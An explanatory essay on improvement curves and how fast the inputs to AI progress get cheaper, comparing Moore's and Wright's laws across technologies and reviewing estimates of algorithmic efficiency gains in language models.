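# Which inputs to AI progress improve like software and which like hardware

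## What an improvement curve measures

An improvement curve is a line fitted to a technology's past costs. It shows how fast the technology has become cheaper, and forecasters extend it to estimate future costs. The engineer Theodore Wright published an early one for aircraft in 1936, and researchers have since fitted them to transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals, milk and beer.

It is harder to fit an improvement curve to artificial intelligence, because an AI system has several inputs that become cheaper in different ways. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Its developers first train it, adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until its output fits a vast stock of examples, and then run it for users. Both stages use compute, or calculation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition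 or multiplication. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) attributes recent progress to more compute, better algorithms and larger, better data sets. The largest training runs likely passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2025, according to a summary of the report on the legal blog Inside Privacy.

Six inputs contribute to this progress. Algorithms are the methods developers use to build and train models, and better ones reach the same capability with less compute. Data are the text, images, code and other examples that models learn from. Chips are the specialised processors that do the calculations, and chip factories make them. Electricity runs and cools the chips. Data centres house them and, together with the surrounding infrastructure, make finished models available for use. The last four inputs together produce compute, so a single figure for "growth in compute"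 can hide four quite different histories.

### Unit cost

Comparing such different things requires a common measure. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) uses unit cost, which is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of a technology's output, such as dollars per transistor or per watt of solar panel.

An improvement curve depends on its unit staying the same over time. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives electricity as a favourable case because a kilowatt-hour is the same quantity in any decade, although part of the historical price paid for cleaner and safer plants. Television sets are a bad case because a set today does far more than one from the 1950s, so the price per set understates the progress. Farmer and Lafond kept such series in their data because little would have remained without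 them.

Among the inputs to AI progress, improvement is hardest to measure for algorithms, because capability has no standard unit like the kilowatt-hour. The usual workaround is to fix a level of performance on a test and count the compute needed to train a model to that level. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of that number.

### Cost against time

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The general form of Moore's law keeps the steady pace and drops the transistors: a technology's unit cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond write it as

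$$c_t = c_0\, e^{\mu t}$$

where $c_0$ is the unit cost at the start, $c_t$ the unit cost after $t$ years, and $\mu$ the yearly rate of change, negative for anything that is getting cheaper. Real costs jump about, so Farmer and Lafond add a random shock to each year's change and let the shocks accumulate. A bad year then shifts the starting point for all later years.

The rate $\mu$ is logarithmic, so a rate of −0.50 means that cost falls in one year to $e^{-0.50}$, or 0.61, of what it was, a fall of 39% rather than 50%. A dollar then buys $e^{0.50}$, or 1.65, times as much. In general, cost falls by a fraction $1 - e^{\mu}$ each year, and the amount a dollar buys grows by a factor of $e^{-\mu}$.

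| Logarithmic rate | Yearly fall in unit cost | Output per dollar, yearly factor | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 2% | 1.02 | 35 years |
| −0.05 | 5% | 1.05 | 14 years |
| −0.121 | 11% | 1.13 | 5.7 years |
| −0.347 | 29% | 1.41 | 2 years |
| −0.50 | 39% | 1.65 | 1.4 years |
| −1.10 | 67% | 3.00 | 7.6 months |

The logarithmic rate and the percentage are nearly equal for technologies that improve slowly, but the gap between them grows as improvement gets faster. The percentage then becomes a poor guide because it can never pass 100. A dollar buys three times as much after a year with a 67% fall and ten times as much after a year with a 90% fall, though the two percentages look fairly close.

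### Cost against cumulative production

Wright's finding concerned output rather than the calendar. The cost of a given design of aeroplane fell as a power of the number already built. He put this down to workers who gained experience with the process and the materials, and to better tools, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) recounts. In symbols,

$$c = c_0 \left(\frac{z}{z_0}\right)^{\omega}$$

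where $z$ is cumulative production, meaning every unit ever made, $z_0$ is its starting value, and $\omega$ is a negative number, the Wright exponent. Each time $z$ doubles, cost shrinks to $2^{\omega}$ of its previous level. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) gives the standard names for the two halves of this: $2^{\omega}$ is the progress ratio, the share of the cost that remains, and $1 - 2^{\omega}$ is the learning rate, the share that disappears. (Machine-learning engineers use "learning rate" for something unrelated, the size of each adjustment during training.)

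Most writers use "Wright's law" and "experience curve" interchangeably for the rule. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) distinguishes them, using "experience curve" for any plot of cost against cumulative production, whatever its shape. Planners also apply the formula to things that hardly exist yet. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), for example, uses it to estimate how the cost of fusion power station components such as magnets and lasers would fall with repeated manufacture.

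Under Moore's law, a buyer who wants a cheaper product only has to wait. If Wright's law holds, and production causes the price to fall, a government or company can make the product cheaper sooner by ordering more of it while it is still expensive.

### Why the two laws look alike

In historical data it is surprisingly hard to tell them apart. Devendra Sahal worked out why in 1979. Suppose cumulative production itself grows at a constant logarithmic rate $r$, so that $z_t = z_0 e^{rt}$. Rearranged, this gives the time elapsed as $t = \ln(z_t/z_0)/r$. Put that into Moore's law and the calendar drops out:

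$$c_t = c_0\, e^{\mu \ln(z_t/z_0)/r} = c_0 \left(\frac{z_t}{z_0}\right)^{\mu/r}$$

This is Wright's law with exponent $\omega = \mu/r$, the yearly cost trend divided by the yearly growth of cumulative production. This relation is called Sahal's identity.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) uses 41 years of data on photovoltaic modules, the solar panels themselves without the mounting and wiring. The natural log of cost changed by −0.121 a year, an 11% fall in cost. The natural log of cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year, a 37% increase in production. Dividing the first rate by the second gives −0.121 / 0.318 = −0.38, which matches the result of fitting Wright's law directly to the yearly changes in cost and production. Since $2^{-0.38}$ is 0.77, each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost by 23%. The yearly rates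 give the same result, because production growing at 37% a year doubles in about 2.2 years, and a cost falling 11% a year drops by 23% in that time.

Solar is typical in this respect. Nagy and colleagues calculated the exponent both ways for 62 technologies and found that the two values were close to equal, because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. Some of the individual fits were poor, and the series were short. Lafond and colleagues give one reason why cumulative production grows so smoothly. It is a running total, so a boom or slump in one year changes it only a little, and it ends up looking much like a plain time trend.

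The two laws give different forecasts when production stops growing at its old rate. If growth in cumulative solar production slows from 0.318 to 0.10 a year, panels still get 11% cheaper every year under Moore's law. Under Wright's law the yearly rate of change becomes −0.38 × 0.10 = −0.038, a fall of under 4%. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, expect such a slowdown, since at current growth solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036. They forecast that solar electricity will cost about 8 dollars per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law and 12 to 15 dollars under Wright's. That gap is small compared with the uncertainty of any forecast for 2050, and they regard the choice between the laws as open.

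Nor has anyone shown that production drives the cost down. Lafond and colleagues treat the correlation as well established and the causation as unproven, partly because cheaper products sell more, which raises production. Wartime is a better test than most periods because armies order weapons for reasons other than a falling price. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reports that in the Second World War accumulated production and a simple time trend each explained roughly half of the fall in the cost of military products. So both laws are probably partly right. AI training methods have no obvious production count, so analysts of AI algorithms can only track cost against time.

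### Software-like, hardware-like and site-built

Improvement curves measure how fast costs fall, but they explain little about why one technology's cost falls 2% a year and another's falls 40%. Much of the difference comes from how an improvement reaches the equipment people use.

A software-like input improves through designs or methods that anyone who has them can copy onto existing equipment at almost no cost. It often improves several-fold a year. If a developer finds a training method that needs half the compute, every chip it already owns does twice the useful work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* bases its scenario on this property, asking how far AI could advance on a constant amount of hardware. A hardware-like input improves only as factories make new units and someone installs them. A better chip design, for example, does not improve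 the chips already installed. Hardware-like inputs improve by a few percent to a few tens of percent a year.

Some physical products are made in large numbers on a production line, while others, such as power stations, are site-built, meaning that crews assemble them on location as partly unique projects. Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, compared energy technologies by unit size and found that small ones, which manufacturers replicate by the million, tend to have higher learning rates than big ones. They also found, in 350 electricity projects, that cost overruns tended to grow with size for hydroelectric, nuclear and thermal plants and to shrink with size for solar and wind. Size accounts for only about a third of the variation in learning rates, and they describe a continuum rather than two separate categories.

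According to a summary by IIT Delhi, Abhishek Malhotra's university, *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, by Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt, compares 12 low-carbon technologies and traces the differences in their cost reductions to how complex their designs are and how much they need to be customised. A solar panel is simple and looks the same in India as in Switzerland, while a nuclear plant has many parts whose interactions engineers cannot fully predict. Schmidt told David Roberts in *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?* that engineers can test a change to a production line at once and then try again, but must wait for the next plant to test a change to a large one. He added that simplicity alone is not enough, because a stone axe takes so few steps to make that there is hardly anything to improve, whereas a solar module takes hundreds.

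Work on location can improve quickly. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of solar and wind farms into the main equipment and everything else, including installation and permits. For solar, both parts have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, but the rest of a wind farm's cost has not fallen. They attribute the difference to size. Solar panels have stayed much the same size, so crews repeat a standard job, while turbines have kept growing and become harder to put up. They therefore expect the cost of wind power to flatten out near 35 dollars per megawatt-hour, however cheap the turbines get. According to IIIEE, an institute at Lund University, Lena Neij and Gregory Nemet see a wider pattern in low-carbon energy, in which the cost of putting equipment in place makes up a growing share of the total as the equipment gets cheaper.

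Some technologies do not get cheaper over time. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has stayed within a factor of about three over 150 years and ended roughly where it began, and the cost of American nuclear power has risen. Of the 66 technologies that Farmer and Lafond collected, 13 showed no statistically significant improvement. Several of those 13 series cover only nine or ten years, so noise could hide a slow decline in cost. Even so, a claim that an AI input is getting cheaper needs evidence specific to that input.

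### Five measures for each input

Five measures are enough to compare a training algorithm with a power station. The first is the unit, chosen to mean the same thing at the start and end of the period. The second is the yearly change in unit cost, and the third is the yearly growth in the quantity in use or in production, both given as a percentage and as a factor. The fourth is the lead time from ordering new supply to having it in use. The fifth is the class, which is either software-like or hardware-like, with site-built as a subclass of hardware.

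The quantity of a product bought can grow because its price falls or because spending on it rises. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, solar production grew by about 37% a year while the price of a module fell by 11%, so spending on modules rose by about 21% a year. With a fixed budget, the falling price would have increased production by only 13% a year. The rest of the growth came from higher spending, and a trend that depends on rising budgets can stop for reasons unrelated to the technology.

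The lead time matters because an input can become cheaper quickly and still be slow to expand. A lower price per chip does not shorten the time it takes to build the factory that makes the chips or the power line that supplies them. Wilson and colleagues found a similar delay with cars, which took unusually long to go from 1% to 50% of their market, even though small, mass-produced units usually spread fast. Roads and much of social life had to change along with them. By contrast, nuclear power's costs rose as builders gained experience, but it still spread where governments strongly supported it.

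## How fast the costs of other technologies have fallen

Much of the evidence on how fast technologies get cheaper comes from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. Bela Nagy and collaborators built it by collecting yearly cost figures for each technology from published work. Farmer and Lafond took most of their 66 series from it, removed near-duplicates and added a few sets from elsewhere, including one on DNA sequencing. They class 43 as chemicals, 10 as energy, and four each as hardware, consumer goods and food, with DNA sequencing in its own class. The series range in length from 8 years for the sweetener sorbitol to 79 years for American milk.

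Their yearly rates run from a fall in unit cost of 57% to a rise of 14%.

| Technology | Years of data | Logarithmic rate | Yearly change in unit cost | Output per dollar, yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −0.84 | −57% | 2.32 |
| Hard disks | 20 | −0.58 | −44% | 1.79 |
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | −39% | 1.65 |
| DRAM (computer memory chips) | 37 | −0.45 | −36% | 1.57 |
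| Laser diodes | 13 | −0.36 | −30% | 1.43 |
| Polyester fibre | 13 | −0.12 | −11% | 1.13 |
| Solar panels | 34 | −0.10 | −10% | 1.11 |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 20 | −0.04 | −4% | 1.04 |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −0.02 | −2% | 1.02 |
| Gas power stations | 10 | about 0 | no clear trend | about 1 |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +0.13 | +14% | 0.88 |

No technology in the data has a rate between those of laser diodes (−0.36) and polyester fibre (−0.12). The five technologies on the faster side of this gap are DNA sequencing and all four products that Farmer and Lafond class as hardware. A rate of −0.50, compounded over the 37 years between the first and last transistor figures, makes a transistor about 100 million times cheaper. Solar panels, which have a reputation for rapid progress, became about 27 times cheaper in 33 years.

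Hardware-like inputs can still get cheaper quickly. Factories have to make every chip, yet digital hardware has got cheaper faster than almost anything else on record. Physical technologies for energy have improved slowly. Six of the 10 energy series are among the 13 with no statistically significant improvement, and no energy technology improved faster than solar panels.

The rates of the fastest technologies are also the least certain. Each rate is an average of yearly changes, and Farmer and Lafond found that those changes were more erratic the faster a technology improved. They speculate that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations. For DNA sequencing, 12 yearly changes averaged −0.84 with a standard deviation of 0.83. If the yearly shocks are independent, the underlying trend could be from about −0.3 to −1.4, so it may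 not have been faster than the trend for hard disks. For transistors the range is only about −0.42 to −0.58.

The nuclear rate of +0.13 is a more reliable guide to the direction of the cost change than to its size. Sustained for 19 years, it would multiply the cost by almost 12, but Farmer and Lafond write that the cost of nuclear electricity rose by a factor of two or three over the period they plot.

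### Biases in the data

Nagy and collaborators included whatever cost series they could find, which is a poor way to draw a sample. Companies and statisticians tend to keep long cost records for products that sell, so technologies that failed early are probably underrepresented.

The large share of chemicals also reflects which data happened to be available. Many of the 43 chemical series stop abruptly because they come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, and all but two of the 43 cover 26 years or fewer. The typical chemical got cheaper by about 6% a year. An average over all 66 technologies is therefore mostly an average over post-war chemicals, and it would be a bad first guess for how fast training algorithms or data centres get cheaper.

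A few of the series measure prices, which include the seller's profit and so can move when competition changes even if manufacturing costs do not. Lafond and colleagues cite work that attributes some of the scatter of solar costs around their trend to industrial dynamics and international trade. Scarcity can also push up the prices of fuels, crops and metals while the methods of producing them improve. In a separate study of more than a hundred minerals, Farmer, Lafond and other collaborators found that every price changed by less than a factor of ten over a century.

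The slow rates of cost decline for household goods are probably underestimates, because some gains in quality, such as those of television sets, went unrecorded.

These faults matter most for the many technologies with rates between 0 and −0.12, where an error of a few percentage points a year could reorder the list. They are too small to explain why digital hardware leads. A shrinking profit margin, for example, can make costs seem to fall faster than they did, but no margin could shrink fast enough for 37 years to look like a 39% yearly fall in cost.

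### Parts that must change together

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, offer an explanation for the differences. They treat a technology as a set of components, whose costs add up to the cost of the whole. A component can be a physical part or a step in a process, such as moving a box across a room, which a factory might do first with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt. Components depend on one another, so a change to one of them affects the costs of $d$ components in all: itself and $d - 1$ others. Engineers then improve the technology by trial and error. Each attempt has four steps:

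1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the $d$ components that a change to it would affect.
3. Draw a new cost at random for each of them.
4. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than the old sum, and otherwise go back to the old ones.

The simplest case is a component that affects only itself, so that $d = 1$. Suppose each attempt to improve it draws a new cost uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If the current cost is $c$, the new draw is lower with probability $c$, and a lower draw averages $c/2$. Each success therefore halves, on average, both the cost and the chance that the next attempt succeeds. The expected cost after $t$ attempts is $1/(1+t)$, so it roughly halves each time the number of attempts doubles.

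When a change affects $d$ components at once, an attempt succeeds only if their new costs add up to less than their old total, $C$. A cheaper version of one part is no help if it raises the cost of neighbouring parts by more than it saves. For draws between 0 and 1, and $C$ no greater than 1, the chance of success is $C^d/d!$. When $C$ is 0.1, one attempt in 10 succeeds if $d$ is 1, one in 200 if $d$ is 2, and one in 6,000 if $d$ is 3.

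In the long run the cost follows a power law:

$$c \propto t^{-1/(\gamma d)}$$

where $\gamma$ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. It equals 1 for the even draws above and is higher when cheap versions are rarer. The total number of components drops out. A design with a thousand parts eventually improves at the same rate as one with ten, provided that each part affects equally few others, although it takes longer to reach that rate.

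If attempts grow in proportion to cumulative production, this is Wright's law with an exponent of $-1/(\gamma d)$. A $\gamma d$ of 1 gives a learning rate of 50%, and a $\gamma d$ of 3 gives about 21%, close to what many studies have found. The solar exponent of −0.38 corresponds to a $\gamma d$ of about 2.6.

If the number of attempts grows at a logarithmic rate $g$ a year, the formula implies that cost falls at a yearly rate of $g/(\gamma d)$. A technology can therefore improve slowly because its parts are highly interdependent or because its engineers' attempts accumulate slowly, and both are likely to be true of a power station.

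In real designs, parts differ in how many other parts they affect. A component can get cheaper when engineers work on it directly or on another component that affects it, and the easiest route is the one that changes the fewest parts. As other components get cheaper, those with no easy route come to make up almost all of the total cost, and their rate of improvement determines how fast it falls. McNerney and colleagues call these components bottlenecks. In their simulations of seven-component designs, cost fell fairly smoothly when four components tied for slowest. When one component was much slower than the rest, cost stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped suddenly.

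Real engineers do better than random draws, because they know some science and remember what failed. They also redesign products so that parts interact less, whereas the model keeps the pattern of connections fixed. No one can yet use the formula to calculate a technology's rate in advance. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that $\gamma$ is hard to measure independently and that $d$ depends on how finely an analyst divides the product into parts.

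### Testing the explanation

Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the central prediction on 27 technologies whose performance had improved by between 3% and 65% a year. Engineers can map which parts of a product affect which others by interviewing its designers, but Basnet and Magee found such a map for only one technology with a known improvement rate. They used patents instead, since inventors usually describe the problems they had to overcome. After reading 60 patents closely, they chose six words or word stems that tend to signal a conflict between parts, such as "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome", and counted them in about 100 highly cited patents for each technology.

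Technologies improved faster when their patents used these words less often. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, and it stayed between 0.41 and 0.81 when Basnet and Magee repeated the calculation on random halves of the sample. Aircraft and electric power transmission had the highest counts, and CT scanners and superconductors the lowest. Word counts are a crude measure of how parts interact, and Basnet and Magee had to leave out genome sequencing because chemical formulas in its patents distorted the count. Still, the result is in the direction the model predicts.

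The engineer Daniel Whitney has a physical explanation for why chips are easier to improve than machinery. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can waste a little of it to isolate each part from the next. Engines and turbines exist to deliver power, which they do efficiently only if each part closely matches the one it drives. Heat, vibration and other side effects also grow in proportion to power, and limits on weight and space force designers to give one part several jobs. This would explain why digital hardware and power stations are so far apart on the list, even though both are physical products.

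A correlation of 0.56 accounts for about 31% of the variation in rates, so interactions explain at most part of it. Basnet and Magee expect another part to come from scaling, meaning how strongly performance responds when designers change a dimension such as size. Transistors are an extreme case, since few other products improve in so many ways from a single kind of change. Farmer and Lafond note that making transistors smaller makes them faster, less power-hungry and cheaper per calculation.

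### Small units and large projects

Engineers get more attempts at technologies with smaller units, and these technologies tend to have higher learning rates. Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan (2020), in *Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies*, collected published learning rates for 41 technologies, from household appliances to hydroelectric plants. For each tenfold reduction in unit size, the learning rate was about 1.5 percentage points higher. On their fitted line, technologies smaller than 10 kilowatts have learning rates above 17%, and those larger than 100 megawatts have rates below 11%. These differences compound with each doubling of installed capacity. If a technology grows from one megawatt installed worldwide to a million, or about 20 doublings, its final unit cost is four times as high with a learning rate of 11% as with one of 17%.

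The fitted line explains only 22% of the variation, and some of that may reflect the type of technology rather than its size. Devices that use energy, such as air conditioners, were the smallest technologies and had an average learning rate of 20%, compared with 14% for storage and 10% for energy supply. Sweerts and colleagues list this mixing of categories as a limitation of their comparison, along with differences in how the original studies calculated learning rates.

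A power station can become cheaper per megawatt because its builders have gained experience or because they have built a bigger one. To separate these effects, Wilson and colleagues recalculated learning rates by counting units instead of megawatts and removing the effect of unit size on cost. Smaller technologies still had higher learning rates, and size again explained about a third of the variation. The researchers also found that cheaper energy-using products have far fewer component parts. Small products are usually also simple, so neither data set can show whether size or complexity causes the difference in learning rates.

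Malhotra and Schmidt's *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* places technologies on a three-by-three grid of design complexity and customisation. Schmidt told Roberts that complexity can be judged by replacing one part and seeing whether other parts have to change. A smartphone has many parts, but it would accept a bigger battery of the same voltage without further changes. Longer blades on a wind turbine would eventually bring it down unless engineers redesigned the rest. Customisation also varies: a solar panel is the same everywhere, a rooftop solar system needs small adjustments for each roof, and insulating an old building needs a new plan every time.

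A technology's place in the grid can change. Wind turbine makers began with many local designs and later settled on common platforms, which they adapt to cold or desert sites with different blade coatings. Large custom projects give engineers fewer chances to learn. Roberts said in the interview that a country may build only one or two and may not share what it learns with others. Malhotra added that studies of carbon capture and storage plants have found little learning from one project to the next.

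The grid is a way of sorting technologies, not a test. Malhotra calls it a heuristic, and he and Schmidt ask other researchers for more systematic and replicable ways of placing technologies in it. An analyst can easily judge solar panels simple and nuclear plants complex after learning that only the panels became cheap. Basnet and Magee's word counts are cruder but less prone to this hindsight bias.

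### Rates estimated from patents

None of the 66 cost series is for software, whose performance researchers have rarely tracked over long periods. Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee tried to fill the gap indirectly in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*. They sorted 5.1 million American patents from 1976 to 2015 by function and underlying knowledge, which gave 1,757 technologies with at least 100 patents each. They then scored each technology by how often its patents lie on the citation paths that connect other inventions. For 30 technologies with directly measured rates of improvement, a closely related score had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the rate. They fitted an equation to those 30 and used it to estimate rates for all 1,757.

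Most technologies had low estimated rates of improvement. The average was 19% a year, more than 60% of the technologies were below 12.5%, and only 201 exceeded the rate for integrated circuits, 36.5%. The 20 fastest all involved software, and the slowest were simple objects such as candles, handles and towing hitches.

| Technology | Estimated logarithmic rate | Performance, yearly factor | Equivalent yearly fall in unit cost |
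|---|---|---|---|
| Network management software | 2.288 | 9.9 | 90% |
| Data management software | 1.781 | 5.9 | 83% |
| Semiconductor devices | 0.426 | 1.53 | 35% |
| Semiconductor manufacturing processes | 0.336 | 1.40 | 29% |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 0.133 | 1.14 | 12% |
| Electric motors and engines | 0.088 | 1.09 | 8% |
| Oil and gas drilling | 0.065 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Candles | 0.028 | 1.03 | 3% |

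The factors for software are uncertain, partly because Singh, Triulzi and Magee define the rate as an exponent but also describe it as a yearly percentage change. If the top figure is a plain percentage, it means a factor of 3.3 a year instead of 9.9. The estimates also go far beyond the measurements behind them. Among the 27 technologies that Basnet and Magee took from the same research programme, the highest measured rate was 65%. Because the fitted equation is exponential, a rise of 0.1 in a score that runs from 0 to 1 multiplies the estimated rate by about 1.9. The ranking of software ahead of chips and chips ahead of drilling is more believable than the size of software's lead.

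Research effort does not seem to explain the order. The number of patents in a technology, a rough proxy for research effort, accounted for only about 2% of the variation in estimated rates. This is compatible with the trial-and-error model, in which the yearly rate depends on how fast the number of attempts is growing, not on how many have already been made.

Direct measurements of software improvement exist mainly for well-known algorithms. According to *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, some of these algorithms have improved very quickly and others more slowly.

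## Algorithms

Outside AI, most algorithms have improved more slowly than the computers that run them. Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced more than 100 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for the same task. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports their finding that between 30% and 43% of the algorithms improved faster than hardware on problems with about a million inputs. Better algorithms also mattered more on larger problems.

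Planning software shows how much the pace can vary within one field. Linear programming finds the best plan under a list of limits, such as the cheapest animal feed that meets certain nutritional needs. Between 1988 and 1995, better methods made one commercial program over 1,000 times faster, or at least 2.7 times a year. From about 2001 to 2020, methods gained only a factor of 9, about 12% a year, while hardware gained a factor of 20, about 17% a year. On harder problems, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, methods gained more than hardware, a factor of 50, or about 23% a year. Better methods also made new problems solvable. In one recent set of test problems, 62% had taken more than 24 hours to solve, and 20 years later they took an average of 104 seconds.

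Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared the effects of better algorithms and better hardware on programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. They ran 2019 programs on 1999 hardware, and programs from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so in that field 20 years of better algorithms helped about as much as 20 years of better hardware.

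### Measuring better training methods

Suppose an AI developer needs 100 units of compute to train a model that scores 60% on a test, and a year later a better method reaches the same score with 40 units. Algorithmic efficiency has risen by a factor of 100/40, or 2.5. If the developer now uses 400 units, its effective compute is 400 × 2.5, or 1,000 units, which is what the old method would have needed to produce as good a model. Over the year, actual compute has grown fourfold and effective compute tenfold. The calculation assumes that the new method has the same advantage at 400 units as at 40, and many estimates of AI progress depend on that assumption.

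The estimated rate of progress can also depend heavily on the target score. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, measured how fast the compute needed for image recognition fell at several levels of accuracy. At 60% accuracy, it halved every 7.7 months, a factor of 2.9 a year. At 88%, about the level of the best recent models, it halved every 0.67 months, which would be a factor of about 250,000 a year.

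A trend line through a few models released close together can have almost any slope. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives an extreme example in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall by a factor of 5 a month, or about 240 million a year.

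Ho and colleagues avoided fixed thresholds in their 2024 paper by fitting one formula to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They covered only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They left out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach it to follow instructions or to reason at length. Their starting point was a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its size and its training data:

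$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the error in predicting text, $N$ the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), $D$ the amount of training text, and $E$ the error that would remain however large $N$ and $D$ became. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods act as if $N$ and $D$ were larger, by factors that grow at a constant rate each year. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N$ times $D$, so the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is the sum of these two rates.

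By this method, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8 months. It therefore fell by a factor of 2.8, or 65%, each year, which later writers usually round to "3 times a year". The 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly factor of 1.8 to 5.3. With updated data, the interval for the yearly factor widens to between 1.5 and 64.

The formula lets methods improve over time but assumes that all developers have equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025) objected in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. A developer with excellent methods might lead the market with a modest data set. Its low error would make data look less useful than it is, and the formula would attribute too much of the improvement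 to the passage of time.

The fitted constants give some reason to suspect this. Ho and colleagues' value for $\beta$ is about 0.04, whereas experiments that keep the method fixed give about 0.37. The estimated rate of progress is a yearly term divided by $\beta$, so a $\beta$ nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. Applied to the whole estimate, this correction would cut the logarithmic rate from 1.04 to 0.12. Algorithmic efficiency would then grow by a factor of 1.12 a year, about the pace at which solar panels get cheaper, instead of 2.8.

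Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass, because the two values of $\beta$ could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the scale of the models in their data. The estimated rate of progress could also be too low, since companies with the most data may also have the best methods. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when the correlation between data and the hidden quality of methods was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5. Anson Ho has called Whitfill's criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

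### Gains that grow with compute

Experiments avoid this bias because the researchers choose both the method and the compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) began with ablations on a small modern language model. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. The model was a Transformer, the 2017 network design used in nearly all current language models.

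Most components had little effect on efficiency. Changing where the network rescales its internal signals improved it by a factor of 1.87, and a better procedure for adjusting the parameters gave a factor of 1.67. A newer way of marking word order gave 1.44, and a newer activation function, the operation each unit applies to its input, gave 1.17. Different schedules for the size of the parameter adjustments changed efficiency by less than 5%.

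The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them predicts that the modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design before 2017, but it was 7.9 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare testing an old part in a new design to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T. Swapping parts one at a time can therefore exaggerate how much each new part helps.

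Adding published estimates for changes they did not test, including better data, raises the total gain from 7.9-fold to about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, which is 290 times the 76-fold estimate.

To find the missing gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes. They subtracted a floor of 1.9, the error that no model can remove, and fitted the rest as a power of training compute $C$:

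$$L_{\text{Transformer}} - 1.9 = 86.2\,C^{-0.093} \qquad L_{\text{LSTM}} - 1.9 = 39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

The Transformer's error falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's at the same error therefore grows as $C^{1 - 0.067/0.093}$, or about $C^{0.28}$, where $C$ is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in $C$ multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 1.9. That advantage was 7.9 times at a high level of error and 29 times at a lower one, and it is about 77 times on the fitted curves at the compute developers used in 2017. Later refinements to the Transformer gave about the same advantage at every size.

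Correcting a mistake in how developers scaled up models produced another gain that grew with compute. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models and little into more data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule now called Chinchilla scaling. The two recipes give similar results at the scale of Kaplan's experiments, but the advantage of Chinchilla scaling grows in larger training runs.

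Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training compute in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the gain. The total gain comes to about 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023, cutting the compute needed by 52% each year. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, untested methods or errors in their own curves could explain the difference.

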